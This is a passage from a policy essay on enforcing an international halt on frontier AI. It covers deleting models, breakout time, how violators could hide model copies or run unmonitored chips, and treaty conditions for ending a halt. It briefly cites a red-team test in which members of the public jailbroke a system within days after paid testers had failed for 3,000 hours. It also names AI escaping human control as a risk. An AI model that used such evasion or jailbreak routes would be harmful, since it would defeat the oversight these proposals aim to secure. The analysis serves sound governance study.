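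Deleting closed models could not set a violator back further than the best open model. The author estimates that open models are six to eight months behind closed ones, and guessed in September that AI capable of fully improving itself was one to two years away at the current pace. On those figures, a violator starting from the best open model would need 18 to 32 months. Much of that range is below the two-year minimum, so deletion would not be enough without also limiting chips. If chip limits halved the violator's speed, it would need three to just over five years.

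Each new open release permanently raises the level of capability that would remain available after a rollback. A government considering a rollback would therefore need to stop the release of stronger open models first. Otherwise, it could destroy the best closed models, and a few months later anyone could download open models that are just as capable.

Deletion might still achieve more than the lag suggests. Today's open models are good at the engineering side of research but poor at judging what to pursue. If the best closed models were close to doing research without expert help, withdrawing them would take away an ability that violators could not easily replace.

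A more serious weakness is that nobody knows how to measure breakout time for AI. Inspectors could estimate Iran's from its centrifuges and its stock of uranium. Estimating it for AI requires predicting how quickly people will make discoveries, and Scher and colleagues point out that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous abilities will appear. The September proposal does not specify who would make the estimate or what would happen if two governments disagreed. Each government would benefit from a limit that hurt its rival's companies more than its own.

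### Whether anyone could verify deletion

Inspectors could watch a company erase its drives, but they couldn't prove that no other copy existed. Even the largest models fit on a portable drive when compressed, so an employee could carry one out. None of Scher's 28 checks is designed to confirm that a model is gone.

Scher doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, so a foreign government might also have a copy of a model already. If the company then deleted its own copy, the foreign government would have a better model than the company did. A government that suspected such a theft would be reluctant to order its own companies to delete their models.

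A hidden copy is much less useful without hardware to run it. Inspectors could allow monitored chips to run only approved models, although each chip would need a trustworthy way to show which model it was running. Scher notes the poor record of a similar idea, the software locks that publishers use to stop people copying films and music. Violators wouldn't need many unmonitored chips either, since about 19 H100s can hold the largest open model.

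Deleting a model's weights would gain little time if the company kept everything else. With the code, the data and the largest data centre, it could repeat the largest known training run in about ten days, not counting post-training. A rollback would therefore also have to cover training data and records, or be combined with strict control of the chips.

In June, an order from the American government led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Anthropic kept the weights and later restored access, so the withdrawal was not a test of deleting models.

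### Papers, staff and other unfinished parts

Neither MIRI nor the September proposal suggests recalling published papers, which would not work anyway. The draft's list of approved methods would presumably include much of what is already public, so people could keep learning it and using it in permitted work.

More could be done to employ AI researchers during a halt. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. Their draft would monitor where AI researchers worked, but it has no employment programme or budget. The cost would be modest. Ho estimates that junior researchers at the leading American companies earn about $350,000 a year. Paying 10,000 people that much would cost $3.5 billion a year, a tenth of the price of one very large data centre. The programme would also maintain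 some researchers' skills, which would be useful to inspectors but also to anyone planning a breakout.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had yet to examine many practical questions in detail. MIRI's draft leaves several definitions and monitoring methods to unwritten annexes. The rollback proposal is much less developed, and does not cover compensation for the owners of deleted models or what would happen to businesses and public services that relied on those models.

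### Objections and replies

A research ban could also fail if the public stopped supporting it. People might object to its effect on free inquiry, especially in countries where courts are suspicious of attempts to block publication in advance. Scher and colleagues answer that the ban would be narrow and that governments already restrict nuclear research. The ban would be narrow compared with science as a whole, but they accept that it might have to be fairly broad within AI. The easiest boundary to enforce would probably be broader than the one they want.

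Another objection is the loss of medical and economic benefits. Finke expects governments to believe that unrestricted AI would bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth. MIRI replies that people could keep using existing models and that research on specific applications could continue. This would preserve much of the benefit, but progress in general-purpose AI improves many applications at once, and specialised projects would not replace all of it. The reply is much weaker for a rollback, which would take away models that people already use.

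Proponents of a halt take the potential harms of surveilling researchers seriously. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and suggests automated reviews that involve people only when something looks wrong. Critics of a pause fear that any global body strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. That reply will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely without a halt. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft would restrain the international body but would not protect researchers from their own governments.

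Opponents also argued in the 2023 pause debate that a ban would drive research underground. They said illegal laboratories could rent chips abroad, and the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most willing to join them. This argument assumed that many countries would stay outside the pause. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would monitor rented chips in member countries, and other countries could not buy chips without special permission. Scher's estimate that research effort would fall a lot also counts against the argument, since most researchers want to work legally. But the people who carried on would probably be less careful than those who stopped.

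The same opponents warned that safety research would suffer. They argued that it is almost inseparable from work on capabilities, citing the use of human feedback to turn raw language models into helpful assistants. They also argued that researchers learn most by testing their ideas on the newest models. MIRI's draft could exempt safety evaluations, but it might ban a new training method that made models both safer and more capable. If safety research stalled, governments would have no good time to end the halt, and support for the halt would probably decline.

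### How a halt would be adjusted or ended

Finke uses the term "relaxation condition" for an event that would let governments raise a compute cap. A good condition should above all track whether AI has become safe to develop. It should also leave governments enough freedom that they do not feel driven to cheat, be easy to verify, and resemble something that has worked in earlier treaties. Finke rates seven possible conditions, and none does well on all four criteria.

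| Condition for relaxing the limit | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | Leaves governments free | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
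| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety tracks the danger best but is hard to define. One option is a test in which paid testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a system for which no tester succeeded on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of attempts. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the limit too early.

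Finke therefore recommends a treaty with an initial term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. The conditions would have to address AI escaping human control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If governments could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

MIRI's draft agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only once researchers have a record of solving safety problems over many years, experts agree that the methods work, and the world has strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored AI project. Member countries would review the agreement every three years. Both the United States and China would have to approve any amendment.

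The two designs differ most in what happens if governments disagree. MIRI's halt would continue, so a dissatisfied government would have to withdraw and give up its large clusters. Finke's would expire, so a government that wanted to race would only need to refuse an extension. Countries have left earlier treaties that had no end date, as the United States did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, so MIRI's halt may be less durable than it looks on paper. A renewal date at least gives a dissatisfied government a reason to wait and the others time to prepare.

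Fixed terms have also caused problems. New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, was two days from expiring in 2021 when the United States and Russia extended it for five years. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has since expired. Governments could reduce the risk of an AI treaty lapsing by agreeing on some conditions at the start and raising the limit in small steps as developers met them, so that no single vote decided whether the halt continued.
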